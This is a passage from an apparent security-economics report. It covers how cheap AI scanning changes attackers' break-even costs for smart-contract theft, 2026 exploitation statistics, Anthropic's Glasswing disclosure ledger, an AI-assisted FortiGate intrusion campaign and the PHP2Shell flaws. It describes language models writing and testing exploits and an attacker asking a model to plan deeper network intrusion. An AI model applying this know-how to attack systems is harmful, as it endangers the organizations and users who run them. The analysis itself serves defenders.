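An attacker pays for a scan whether or not the contract has a flaw. In the attacker's rule, the cost of a scan is therefore a per-target cost. Let s be that cost, h the share of scans that find a usable flaw, and B the amount the attacker can steal from a vulnerable contract. Scanning contracts of a given size pays when

hB > s, or B > s/h

GPT-5's scan cost $1.22 per contract and found a flaw in 2 of 2,849, or about one in 1,425. The smallest balance worth scanning for was therefore about $1,738. If the cost of a scan halves to $0.61 and the hit rate stays the same, the figure falls to $869. Contracts holding $1,000 would then be worth scanning when they weren't before. (Once an attacker has found a flaw, any sum larger than the transaction fee is worth taking.)

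The $1,738 figure is uncertain because it rests on only two flaws found in 2,849 contracts. That result is consistent with a true rate of about one in 400 to one in 12,000, so the smallest balance worth attacking could be as low as $480 or as high as $14,000. Halving the cost of a scan would halve this minimum balance, whatever its true value.

Gervais and Zhou (2025) did a similar calculation with more cautious assumptions in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*. Their system, A1, lets a language model study a contract, write an exploit, test it on a copy of the blockchain and revise it based on the result. With six models, it exploited 26 of 36 contracts that real attackers had robbed. The whole experiment cost $335, or about $13 per contract exploited. *V2E* (2026) reports that an independent rebuild of A1 exploited 22 of the same 36, so the result roughly holds up.

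For the break-even calculation, Gervais and Zhou assume that a scan costs $3, that one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, and that the searcher has an even chance of getting there before a rival. An attacker then needs

$3 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = $6,000

They compare this with a defender who looks for flaws in other people's contracts and reports them for a reward. If the reward is 10% of the money at risk, the defender needs contracts holding $60,000.

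| Searcher | Cost per scan | Flaws found | Chance of being first | Share kept | Smallest balance now | After scan costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, using the scan by Xiao, Killian and colleagues | $1.22 | 1 in 1,425 | 100% | 100% | $1,738 | $869 |
| The same attacker with an even chance of being first | $1.22 | 1 in 1,425 | 50% | 100% | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Attacker, Gervais and Zhou | $3 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 100% | $6,000 | $3,000 |
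| Reward hunter, Gervais and Zhou | $3 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10% | $60,000 | $30,000 |

GPT-5's scan cost $3,476. With only an even chance of exploiting the flaws before rivals did, an attacker would have lost money on average, taking in about $1,850. Rivals are a real concern for attackers, since other people also found both flaws.

A contract must hold ten times as much money to be profitable for a reward hunter as for an attacker, entirely because the reward is 10% of what an attacker could steal. Cheaper AI lowers both thresholds but leaves this ratio the same. Contracts holding between $6,000 and $60,000 are profitable for attackers but not for reward hunters, so only their owners have a financial reason to check them.

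Owners are in a better position than reward hunters. They have to scan only their own contract, and they keep the whole benefit of a prevented theft. With $6,000 at stake and a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, a $3 scan can prevent an expected loss of up to $6. But a scan helps only if the owner is still involved and able to act. Xiao, Killian and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one of the flawed contracts and found no way to contact the developers of the other. Many contracts also can't be changed once they are on the blockchain. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 541 past thefts, only 153 of which involved contracts designed to let the owner replace the code.

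Owners also have to act early. Gervais and Zhou traced how long 19 of the flaws had existed before the theft. Their figures imply that about half had been open for more than a day and about 40% for more than a week. They write that half were open for more than 24 days, but that doesn't fit their table. An owner who first scanned a contract a week after releasing it would therefore have been too late in about 60% of these cases.

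### Newer models and the cost of searching

A higher hit rate lowers the smallest worthwhile balance just as a cheaper scan does. EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, tests models on 117 flaws and gives some idea of how fast they have improved. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, GPT-5 scored 31.9% on writing exploits and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2%. The best score in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* was 61.1%. If the hit rate in a real scan rose in the same proportion as from GPT-5's score to either of the higher scores, and each scan still cost $1.22, the smallest worthwhile balance would fall from $1,738 to between about $770 and $910.

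This estimate is rough because the flaws in EVMbench come mostly from code audits and may be easier or harder than those in a random contract. The newer model may also cost more per scan. However, Xiao, Killian and colleagues found that the amount of text a model processes for each successful exploit fell by about two-thirds over roughly six months, which lowers the cost if prices stay the same.

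Huang and colleagues spared agents the search by telling them which function in the contract was faulty and what type of flaw it had. On 200 past thefts, GPT-5.5 took an average of 43.7% of what the real thief had taken, at $2.39 per attempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 37% at $0.37. Dividing cost by share taken gives an AI cost of about $5.50 for GPT-5.5 and $1 for DeepSeek for the equivalent of one full theft. GPT-5 spent $1,738 on each flaw it found by scanning, more than 300 times the GPT-5.5 figure. The models and contracts differ, but the size of the gap suggests that nearly all the cost lies in finding a vulnerable contract.

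This matters for an ordinary backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities because an attacker who works from published flaws doesn't pay for that search. They still have to find out which organizations run the software, but scanning the internet for exposed systems is usually cheap.

The agents were worse at repairing contracts than at exploiting them. For 94 contracts that their owners could update, Huang and colleagues replayed the original attack and some legitimate transactions against the repaired version. GPT-5.5's repairs stopped the attack in 48% of cases, but stopped it without breaking the legitimate transactions in only 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the attack in 99% of cases but kept the contract working in only 1%. Testing patches is also a large part of the cost of fixing ordinary software, so AI may lower the attacker's costs faster than the defender's.

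### Thefts in 2026

Cheap scanning should lead to more thefts from small and neglected contracts, and there is some evidence of this. The *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report*, by the blockchain security company Beosin, counts 33 attacks on old contracts in the first half of 2026 on BNB Chain, the current name of the network that GPT-5 scanned. Each attack caused losses of between $10,000 and several hundred thousand dollars. Beosin says that attackers use AI tools to scan obsolete contracts in bulk.

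CertiK, another security company, found a similar trend. According to LCX, CertiK counted 73 thefts in the first half of 2026 that exploited code at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025, which is more than three times the previous rate.

Neither count proves that AI was responsible. A CertiK investigator told the same outlet that it is difficult to prove whether an attacker used AI to find a flaw, and DL News also reports that researchers struggle to identify AI-assisted thefts. Other factors could also explain the attacks on old contracts. The number of old contracts grows every year, and attackers may have turned to them because newer ones are better protected. Both companies also sell security services.

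The size of the thefts does fit the economics. If a person paid $50 an hour spent one hour on each contract and found flaws as rarely as GPT-5 did, each flaw would cost about $71,000 to find, so searching for $10,000 thefts would lose money. The real cost is lower because people don't search at random, but it would have to be about a seventh of that for these thefts to break even.

The ten largest incidents still accounted for 84% of all losses in the first half of 2026, according to Beosin. One of them was a $282 million theft that relied on deceiving a wealthy individual. Small thefts can therefore become much more common without greatly changing the industry's total losses, even though the owner of a small contract is now much more likely to be robbed.

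### What carries over to ordinary companies

Most companies don't hold money that an intruder can take just by running code. The intruder still has to turn access into money, and people do part of that work for each victim. If this work costs $5,000 per paying victim, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the AI cost of finding a way in is $1,738, the smallest worthwhile payment is $6,738. Halving the AI cost lowers that payment by 13%, to $5,869, compared with a 50% fall for the smart contract.

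Detection is also a bigger risk for someone attacking a company's network than for someone attacking a smart contract. The smart contract attacker can rehearse on an exact copy, and if a step fails, the blockchain can cancel the whole transaction, so the attacker loses little more than the fee. An intruder usually can't rehearse on a copy of a company's network, and a failed attempt may alert its staff. Extortionists also have to stay in contact with their victims, which gives the police more chances to trace them. Stealing from a smart contract is a crime too, and the thief still has to launder the money, but the experiments don't account for either.

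Xiao, Killian and colleagues expect agents to go after any code that leads to valuable assets, including forgotten login libraries and obscure logging services. The skills probably transfer, since both kinds of attack require reading code and finding cases that its author missed. But their scan measured profit only for programs that hold money, so it can't show that attacking a logging service would be profitable.

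A small holding is safe only while attacking it costs more than it yields, and this part of the result does carry over to other systems. An organization that left a flaw unfixed because "we are too small to attack" was relying on this, usually without working out either figure. Its risk acceptance should record what an attacker would gain and roughly what the attack would cost, and the organization should repeat the comparison when AI gets cheaper. The most urgent acceptances to review are for systems where an intruder can turn access into money with little further work, such as gift-card balances, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud accounts on which an intruder can run up a computing bill.

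## What attackers exploited in 2026

Records of real attacks should show whether criminals and spies are using the cheap exploits that AI models can write. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly attacked flaws rose slowly while the number published rose fast. People who think the backlog has become unsafe and those who think exploitation remains rare both cite these records.

### VulnCheck's count for January to June

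The widest count comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits and adds a CVE to its own list of known exploited vulnerabilities when someone reports evidence of a real attack. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers the 495 flaws the company added between January and June. Seventy-nine organizations were the first to report at least one of them, led by Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites and reported 70. Attackers used 61 of the 495 against VulnCheck's decoys, which are real machines with real flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

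The number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous half-year to 495, while the number of published CVEs rose 45%. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). But the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

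VulnCheck's breakdown by age shows how early attacks could hold steady while the median fell. The table compares the first half of 2026 with half of the 2025 total.

| Time from publication to first evidence of attack | Average half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (attacked on or before publication day) | 128 | 116 | −9% |
| 1 to 31 days | 40 | 75 | +88% |
| 32 to 365 days | 114 | 156 | +37% |
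| More than a year | 160 | 148 | −8% |
| All | 442 | 495 | +12% |

Fewer flaws were already under attack when they became public, and more came under attack in the year after. The changes in the two middle rows are too large to be chance, but the declines in the other rows could be due to chance. The row for flaws more than a year old matters most to an organization with a long-standing backlog, and it shows no increase.

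A third of the 495 flaws were in content management systems, the software that runs websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. An organization that doesn't use such software has considerably fewer of these flaws to consider. The count also depends on who catalogs flaws. VulnCheck links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack and two similar companies, which began assigning CVEs to plugin flaws in bulk.

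### Why other counts seem to disagree

Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), from the security arm of an insurer, covers April to June. New vulnerability disclosures rose 36% from the previous quarter, to more than 20,700, while additions to CISA's list rose about 10%. In 67% of the ransomware cases that Beazley's staff investigated, the attackers had logged in with stolen credentials, usually through a remote-access service. Another 14% began with malware that a victim had installed, so at most 19% began with an exploited vulnerability.

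Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% in the 2025 edition. This is compatible with Beazley's result because Verizon counts many kinds of breaches, including espionage, while Beazley counts ransomware cases among the organizations that called it in. Verizon's data end in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so that model and its successors can't have caused the rise to 31%.

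Beazley's share for stolen credentials had been 74% in the first quarter, according to Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026). The decline since then may mean that exploits account for a larger share, but Beazley says exploit-based attacks rise and fall each quarter with the supply of zero-days.

The sources differ most on how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Rapid7 found an average of three days for July to September. VulnCheck's median is 80 days. Rapid7 followed 43 newly exploited flaws, all of high or critical severity. VulnCheck includes flaws of any severity and age, so an attack on a five-year-old plugin flaw counts as more than 1,800 days.

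Rapid7's three-day average may include zero-days, or it may be a median. If 29% of the attacks came after the first week, a mean of three days is possible only if nearly all the others came within about a day of disclosure or some came before it.

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, measures the time from a patch's release to the first attack. The average was 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023. Attacks that come before the patch lower this average, so it can fall when zero-days become more common, even if attackers take just as long as before to exploit a published flaw.

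| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age with new evidence of attack | January to June 2026 | 495, median 80 days after publication |
| Beazley Security | Ransomware cases its staff investigated | April to June 2026 | 67% began with stolen credentials |
| Rapid7 | Newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | July to September 2026 | 43, average 3 days after disclosure |
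| Mandiant | Time from patch to first attack | 2023 | Average 5 days |
| Verizon | Breaches of many kinds | To November 2025 | 31% began with a vulnerability |

VulnCheck's count, like an EPSS score, covers attacks anywhere, not just those on a particular organization. Beazley's and Verizon's figures give the share of break-ins that came through vulnerabilities, which can fall even as the number of such break-ins rises.

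### July to November

Disclosures kept accelerating in the second half of the year. Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*). Patching work didn't grow in proportion, because one monthly Windows update fixes many flaws at once.

By November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs published in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next day, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck again put the share of CVEs exploited at about 1.4%.

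If that 1.4% share meant the same thing in November as in June, it would imply about 1,400 newly exploited flaws in under eleven months, compared with 884 in all of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's and CISA's lists with others. It shows 674 new entries in the first eight months of 2026, or about 84 a month, almost exactly VulnCheck's pace for the first half. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, the pace would have had to more than triple after August. The 1.4% is probably the first-half figure repeated.

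CISA's list grew faster than VulnCheck's. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by November 27, against 224 in 2025. The 2025 figure probably also stops at November 27, because SCADA StrangeLove counted 245 for the full year. The number of Cisco flaws added rose from 7 to 22. CISA lists far fewer flaws than VulnCheck, so the 45% rise may partly reflect a change in how it chooses them.

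*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google also found an increase, from an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month. Subtracting them leaves about 7 a month that attackers first used after a fix was available, up from about 2.5. These numbers are small, but they agree with VulnCheck's table, where the growth is in flaws attacked after publication.

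A Google analyst quoted by Greig (2026), writing for The Record, suggested the reason may be that attackers find it easier to have AI compare a program's old and new versions and build an exploit from the difference than to look for new zero-days. The laboratory tests on Android and Windows show that this method works, but Google doesn't report how many of the exploits attackers built this way.

Rapid7's 43 exploited flaws in the third quarter are only modestly above the 2025 average. SecurityBrief UK's *Rapid7 warns exploited software flaws more than double* (2026) gives 146 for that year, or about 37 a quarter, up from 71 in all of 2024. For the second quarter of 2026, Rapid7 (2026) reported that high and critical disclosures had doubled in a year, to 8,539. Its press release describes the growth in exploited flaws as both a rise "from 8% to 40%" and a jump of "up to 40%", so the growth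 figure isn't usable.

### Does the record show that AI has not raised the risk?

Christiaan Beek, who runs Rapid7's intelligence team, thinks company boards confuse the surge in AI-driven vulnerability discovery with a surge in exploitation, which "hasn't materialized". VulnCheck calls the effect of AI so far "real but modest". The most common argument for this view is that a falling share of flaws is exploited, but it is also the weakest.

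The share of CVEs that attackers exploit depends on how many CVEs people publish, which changes for reasons unrelated to attackers. Zero Day Clock doesn't calculate this share, partly because the CVE program has let more organizations issue identifiers. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that growth in monthly publications had already sped up in October 2022, before AI could explain it. Only 24 of the 100 organizations that issue the most CVEs had recently sped up measurably.

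The share of flaws that are attacked can also fall without the danger falling. VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, so the 200 attacked within a month were about 0.6% of them, compared with about 0.8% in an average half of 2025. Each new flaw was less likely to be attacked, but an organization whose software had 45% more flaws than before would still have had about as many attacked ones to deal with. It would also have had more flaws to sort through to find them.

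Like EPSS, a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure the number of victims. In June, a criminal group used one zero-day in Oracle's PeopleSoft against more than 100 organizations, but that adds only one flaw to the count. Ransomware gangs named almost 60% more victims on their websites in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Beazley Security. Most ransomware cases began with stolen credentials, so vulnerabilities probably account for only part of that increase.

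The first evidence of attacks also often comes late, appearing more than a month after publication for 304 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws (61%). Most flaws published in May and June, when disclosures were growing fastest, had therefore had little chance to reach the list. VulnCheck says it is too early to know whether exploitation will follow.

The strongest models were also hard to get. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations from April, and in June the US government briefly barred foreign access to it. A public version called Fable came out on July 1, the day after VulnCheck's period ended. But attackers still had capable tools, since models available in 2025 could cheaply reproduce half of a large set of recent flaws. If the labor of writing exploits had been the only thing holding attackers back, those models should have had some visible effect on early exploitation by mid-2026.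 They did not, which supports Florêncio and Herley's theory that attackers run short of profitable victims first.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which it describes as close to the overall rate of 1.4%. But the overall rate isn't directly comparable, because it divides the 495 new entries on the list, including old flaws, by the number of CVEs published in the same half-year. Only 347 of the 495 had come under attack within a year of publication, so attackers had used at most 1% of the flaws published between January and June, and perhaps as few as 0.6%. By that measure, attackers used AI-found flaws at least as often as others of similar age. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and some of the 1,061 may be older than the flaws they are compared with.

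AI-found flaws may well be more useful to attackers. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that half of them let an attacker run code on the victim's machine remotely. However, the main worry about backlogs is that AI will write exploits for flaws that people found years ago. This evidence doesn't address that worry, since an AI-written exploit for a 2019 flaw wouldn't appear among the 14.

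Rapid7's most direct evidence has a similar gap. In the third quarter, 8% of the threat reports it tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack, and people still chose the targets. Investigators can sometimes detect an AI agent operating inside a network, but they can rarely tell whether the attacker used AI to write the exploit.

### Does faster exploitation show that the backlog has become dangerous?

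The drop in the median from 120 to 80 days may not mean that attackers got faster, because a surge in publications can lower the median by itself. Suppose attackers start using 400 flaws in a half-year, 200 of them less than 120 days old and 200 older, so the median is 120 days. Publications then rise 45%. If attackers use the same proportion of new flaws, they now use 290 new ones, but still 200 older ones, because those were published in earlier years. The median falls below 120 days, although attackers are no quicker to exploit any flaw.

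The surge in disclosures can't fully explain the rise in exploitation in 2026. By Beazley's count, disclosures rose 18.5% in the first quarter and 36% in the second, after years of changes that mostly stayed within 10%. But exploitation of flaws aged between 32 days and a year rose 37%, and most of those flaws predate the surge. Flaws from the second quarter had barely reached 32 days by the end of June. Either attackers were using more of the flaws from 2025 and early 2026, or reporters were catching more of the attacks.

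Better reporting is a plausible explanation. VulnCheck now issues CVEs itself, and it issued 34 of the 495. If more organizations run sensors and more researchers publish evidence of exploitation, the list will grow and the apparent delay will shrink even if attackers behave the same way.

The amount of public exploit code is also a poor guide to exploitation. Rapid7 counted 76% more of it in the second quarter than a year earlier. But Peterson (2026), who reviews such code for VulnCheck, reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for high-profile flaws. His team most often rejects GitHub projects because they contain no exploit.

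Exploitation also began speeding up before AI could account for much of the change. Mandiant's average time to exploit had already fallen to five days in 2023, when GPT-4 was new and no published test had shown a model reliably exploiting real flaws.

Even if attackers have become faster, the effect on a backlog depends on the age of its flaws. Speed matters most for a flaw published last week, because it leaves less time to test a patch. For flaws that have sat unfixed for years, the useful figure is the chance of a first attack in the next six months, which can be estimated from VulnCheck's counts. About 48,000 CVEs were published in 2025. Attackers began exploiting 156 flaws aged between one month and a year, or about 0.3% of a year's output. Of the roughly 318,000 CVEs that EPSS covers, about 260,000 are more than a year old, and attackers began exploiting 148 of those, or about 0.06%.

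A flaw from the past year was thus around five times as likely to have its first known attack as an older one, and only the newer group shows an increase. An organization that accepted a flaw three months after publication because nobody had attacked it yet should review that decision before one it made about a flaw from 2018. Both percentages are averages over all software and exclude flaws already on the list, which attackers may be using more heavily. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), Microsoft's analysis of real attacks, finds exploitation concentrated in a small group of high-impact flaws, so most flaws are less likely to be attacked than the average and a few are much more likely.

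### Unfixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger

Some flaws are known to the people who found them but not yet to the organizations that run the software. Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7 to find vulnerabilities in important software before attackers do. Selected companies and open-source groups use Mythos Preview on their own code. Anthropic scans other open-source projects, reports what it finds to their maintainers, and lists those findings in a public ledger.

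VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) sharply criticizes Glasswing's results. By November 2 the ledger's total was 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. The number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since September 8, while the total had grown by almost 12,000. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's CVEs, and found evidence of attacks on two of them.

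Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists more fixes for the same date, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported to maintainers. Neither VulnCheck nor Anthropic explains the gap between 217 and 629. The share fixed also depends heavily on which total is used. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that Anthropic hasn't reported to anyone, and maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. By Anthropic's count, 12% of the flaws it reported had been patched. In May the figure was 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to a message by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

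Even 12% is low, and the quality of the reports may be part of the reason. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Anthropic says patches take a long time to create.

The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across the whole project. VulnCheck's count of 217 is therefore evidence of how slowly open-source projects act on reports, but it doesn't show how many flaws the project has fixed overall.

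About 4,460 reported flaws still had no patch on November 2. An organization that runs the affected software can't fix them or formally accept the risk, because it doesn't know about them. Attackers will also be able to use each future patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. Only two attacks have been found so far, but this is weak evidence that the flaws are harmless, because many of them are not yet public.

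Delay is also risky. The ledger's count of duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Some of these may be flaws that Claude reported twice, but where somebody else found the same flaw, an attacker with a similar tool could have found it too.

### Data that would separate the two views

The most useful data would follow each quarter's newly published flaws for the same length of time, such as a year, and record when each flaw was first attacked. That would keep a surge of new CVEs from distorting the share and the median. The comparison should use the same sensors throughout and only CVE issuers whose publication habits haven't changed, which by Empirical Security's test include most of the 100 largest.

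If attackers ignored old flaws because exploiting them took too much labor, first attacks on flaws more than a year old should become more common as that labor falls, especially on flaws that never had a public exploit. VulnCheck counted 148 first attacks on flaws that old in the first half of 2026. Counts of this size vary by chance, so a later half-year would have to reach about 185 to suggest a real increase, and a doubling would be unmistakable. Sorting the old flaws by type would help show whether AI is the cause. If it is, attacks should rise after July 1, when Fable became public, and rise most on the kinds of software where models succeed in the laboratory, such as open-source libraries.

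Lists of exploited flaws don't count victims, but incident responders such as Beazley, Mandiant and Verizon could publish how many intrusions began with a vulnerability, how old it was and whether a patch existed at the time. If more victims fall to flaws that had a patch for over a year, old risk acceptances are failing, even if the lists stay the same length. If the increase comes entirely from flaws less than a month old, organizations need to patch new flaws faster, but their older acceptances are about as sound as before. The next edition of Verizon's report should be the first to cover the months after Mythos Preview, if it comes out on the usual schedule.

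## Two incidents of 2026: the FortiGate intrusions and the PHP flaws

Early in 2026, an attacker with modest skills used commercial AI models to break into more than 600 firewalls without exploiting a flaw in any of them. In October, audits using AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and most attackers who tried to exploit them failed. The firewall campaign adds little or nothing to lists of exploited vulnerabilities, and the PHP flaws add only two entries.

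### The FortiGate campaign

Companies use FortiGate firewalls, made by Fortinet, to filter traffic and let staff connect from outside. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the 2026 intrusions to a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill, probably financially motivated. The attacker scanned the internet for the firewalls' management pages, tried common passwords, and got in where a password alone was enough. Between January 11 and February 18, this worked on more than 600 devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. Some organizations owned several devices, so there were fewer victims than devices.

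The settings stored on each firewall included passwords and a map of the network behind it. In several organizations the attacker then copied the complete database of account credentials and targeted the backup servers, a common step before a ransom demand. Amazon doesn't report any ransom, so the campaign may have earned little. That would fit Herley's view that turning access into money is the harder part of the crime.

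Attackers don't need AI to guess passwords in bulk. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers with a short list of factory passwords. The FortiGate attacker used at least two commercial AI models, mainly for work around and after the break-in, such as writing tools, sorting stolen settings and planning the next step. In one case the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked for a plan to get further into it. This work differs from network to network, so it belongs to the per-target cost m. Suppose it takes ten hours at $50 an hour, and one network in 20 yields $5,000. The attacker then spends $500 per network to earn an average of $250. If AI cuts the work to two hours, the cost falls to $100 and ordinary companies become worth attacking.

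The attacker also tried to exploit CVEs from 2019, 2023 and 2024, and largely failed. According to the attacker's notes, some victims had patched, others had closed the connections the exploits needed, and some ran versions without the flaw. The attacker couldn't repair an exploit that didn't work and moved on to easier targets. This is only weak evidence that unskilled attackers can't exploit an organization's backlog of unfixed flaws, because some of the attempts failed against flaws the victims had already fixed, and the models available in January were weaker than those available by autumn.

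Amazon learned all this because the attacker left plans, tools and victims' data on an open server. More careful criminals leave less behind, so the campaign may be better evidence of what a careless beginner can do with AI than of what criminals in general do.

### Weaknesses that carry no CVE

The CVE catalogue covers flaws in products, such as a password that a manufacturer builds into every unit, but not customers' choices, such as setting a weak password or opening a management page to the whole internet.

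EPSS scores only published CVEs, so it could not have warned the owners of these firewalls. Published CVSS scores also cover only CVEs, although anyone can apply the formula to another weakness. Under version 3.1, a management page that strangers can reach and whose password they can guess would score 9.8, the same as many critical software flaws. But no database publishes that score, so a company that patches by CVSS cutoff would miss the page. It could have cleared its entire backlog and still been among the victims. The gap is large, since most of Beazley Security's ransomware cases began with stolen credentials.

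An organization can close the gap by listing every management page and remote-access service that outsiders can reach, and noting which accept a password alone. Each entry should then need a risk acceptance, as an unfixed CVE does. The decision is usually easy under the defender's rule. If requiring a second proof of identity costs $2,000 in staff time and a break-in would cost $2 million, the change pays for itself once the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.1%. A contractor who manages customers' firewalls remotely can't close the management pages, but can restrict them to known addresses, as AWS recommends.

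### PHP2Shell from first sign to emergency patch

The two PHP flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, became known as PHP2Shell. Either could let someone without an account run commands on a web server under the right conditions. The flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*.

PHP's maintainers had known about the problem behind CVE-2026-109618 for two years, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, which funds much of their work. In 2024 a developer noticed the first signs while fixing something else that an outside audit had found. The team suspected that an attacker could exploit the problem, but found no way to do it. Every fix they considered would break existing software, create new ways to crash servers, or force changes to many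 third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree, and stopped and restarted work over many months.

On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI program. Twelve days later it reported a way to take over servers through the 2024 problem. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another method of attack on August 24. The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the later audits with revealing the danger. The auditors' skill may therefore have been decisive, even though AI tools sped up their work.

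The fix took 71 days. The maintainers gave it to large hosting companies in advance, so WordPress.com could announce on release day that its sites were already safe (Stewart, 2026, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). But the two CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on October 20, before the patches were out. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had mistakenly posted a video of a working attack. The foundation also accuses Chainguard, the company behind the survey on knowingly unpatched flaws, of publishing repaired software early and so letting attackers study the fix before most users could install it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. The maintainers released the patches on October 21, a day earlier than planned.

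*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon's sensors recorded an exploitation attempt on October 17, four days before the patches. Whittaker thinks highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Independent discovery is plausible, since Calif and OpenAI separately identified the same root cause. Like other zero-days, the two flaws had no EPSS score at that point.

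### What the decoys recorded

Several groups ran decoy servers, some deliberately unpatched, to see whether the attacks worked. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) covers one network of sensors, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports results from two others. In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (2026), the security researcher James Pavur describes a public contest in which he put $500 of bitcoin on an unpatched server that cost $2.50 a month and invited anyone to take it.

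| Observer | Period | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 21 to 28 | 209,276, from 414 addresses | 2, both from one address |
| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab | To October 26 | More than 50,000, from over 600 addresses | No figure |
| Adel Karimi of Perplexity | To October 26 | No figure | 35, on a server set up to favor the attack |
| Pavur | About 26 hours in late October | Tens of thousands of people | 1 |

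Pavur wanted to know whether fairly unskilled people with AI could exploit the flaws, and his answer was "Not yet." According to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), the winner needed about 19 hours and wrote an exploit for that server's particular configuration. The contest is limited evidence because the crowd overloaded the server, which may have made the attack harder, and a $500 prize wouldn't tempt many professionals.

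The difficulty of exploiting the two flaws barely affected their CVSS scores, which were both 9.2. Under version 4.0, a remote flaw that gives full control scores 9.3 with no obstacles and 9.2 with one. If that version was used, an obstacle that defeated nearly everyone in Pavur's contest lowered the score by 0.1.

### Did mass exploitation follow?

By October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). On October 23, Palo Alto Networks' research group linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but it withdrew the claim two days later.

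The first substantial campaign came to light at the end of the month. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes findings by the security company Dream, which suspects a Chinese group. The attackers used PHP2Shell to run commands on Palo Alto Networks firewalls and a separate Linux flaw to gain full control. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, puts the total at 24 firewalls in four countries, some linked to the US government. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reports that attackers had compromised no WordPress site, although more than 22 million exposed PHP installations were potentially vulnerable.

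The difference may come from a cost between F and m, the cost of adapting an exploit to each configuration. Dream found an exploit adapted to one firewall product, with a separate profile for each version, and Pavur's winner also had to adapt the attack to one server. If every configuration needs its own adaptation, an attacker can spread the cost of one adaptation over thousands of identical firewalls, but not over as many websites, because websites vary much more. AI could make the same flaw more dangerous by cutting the cost of each adaptation.

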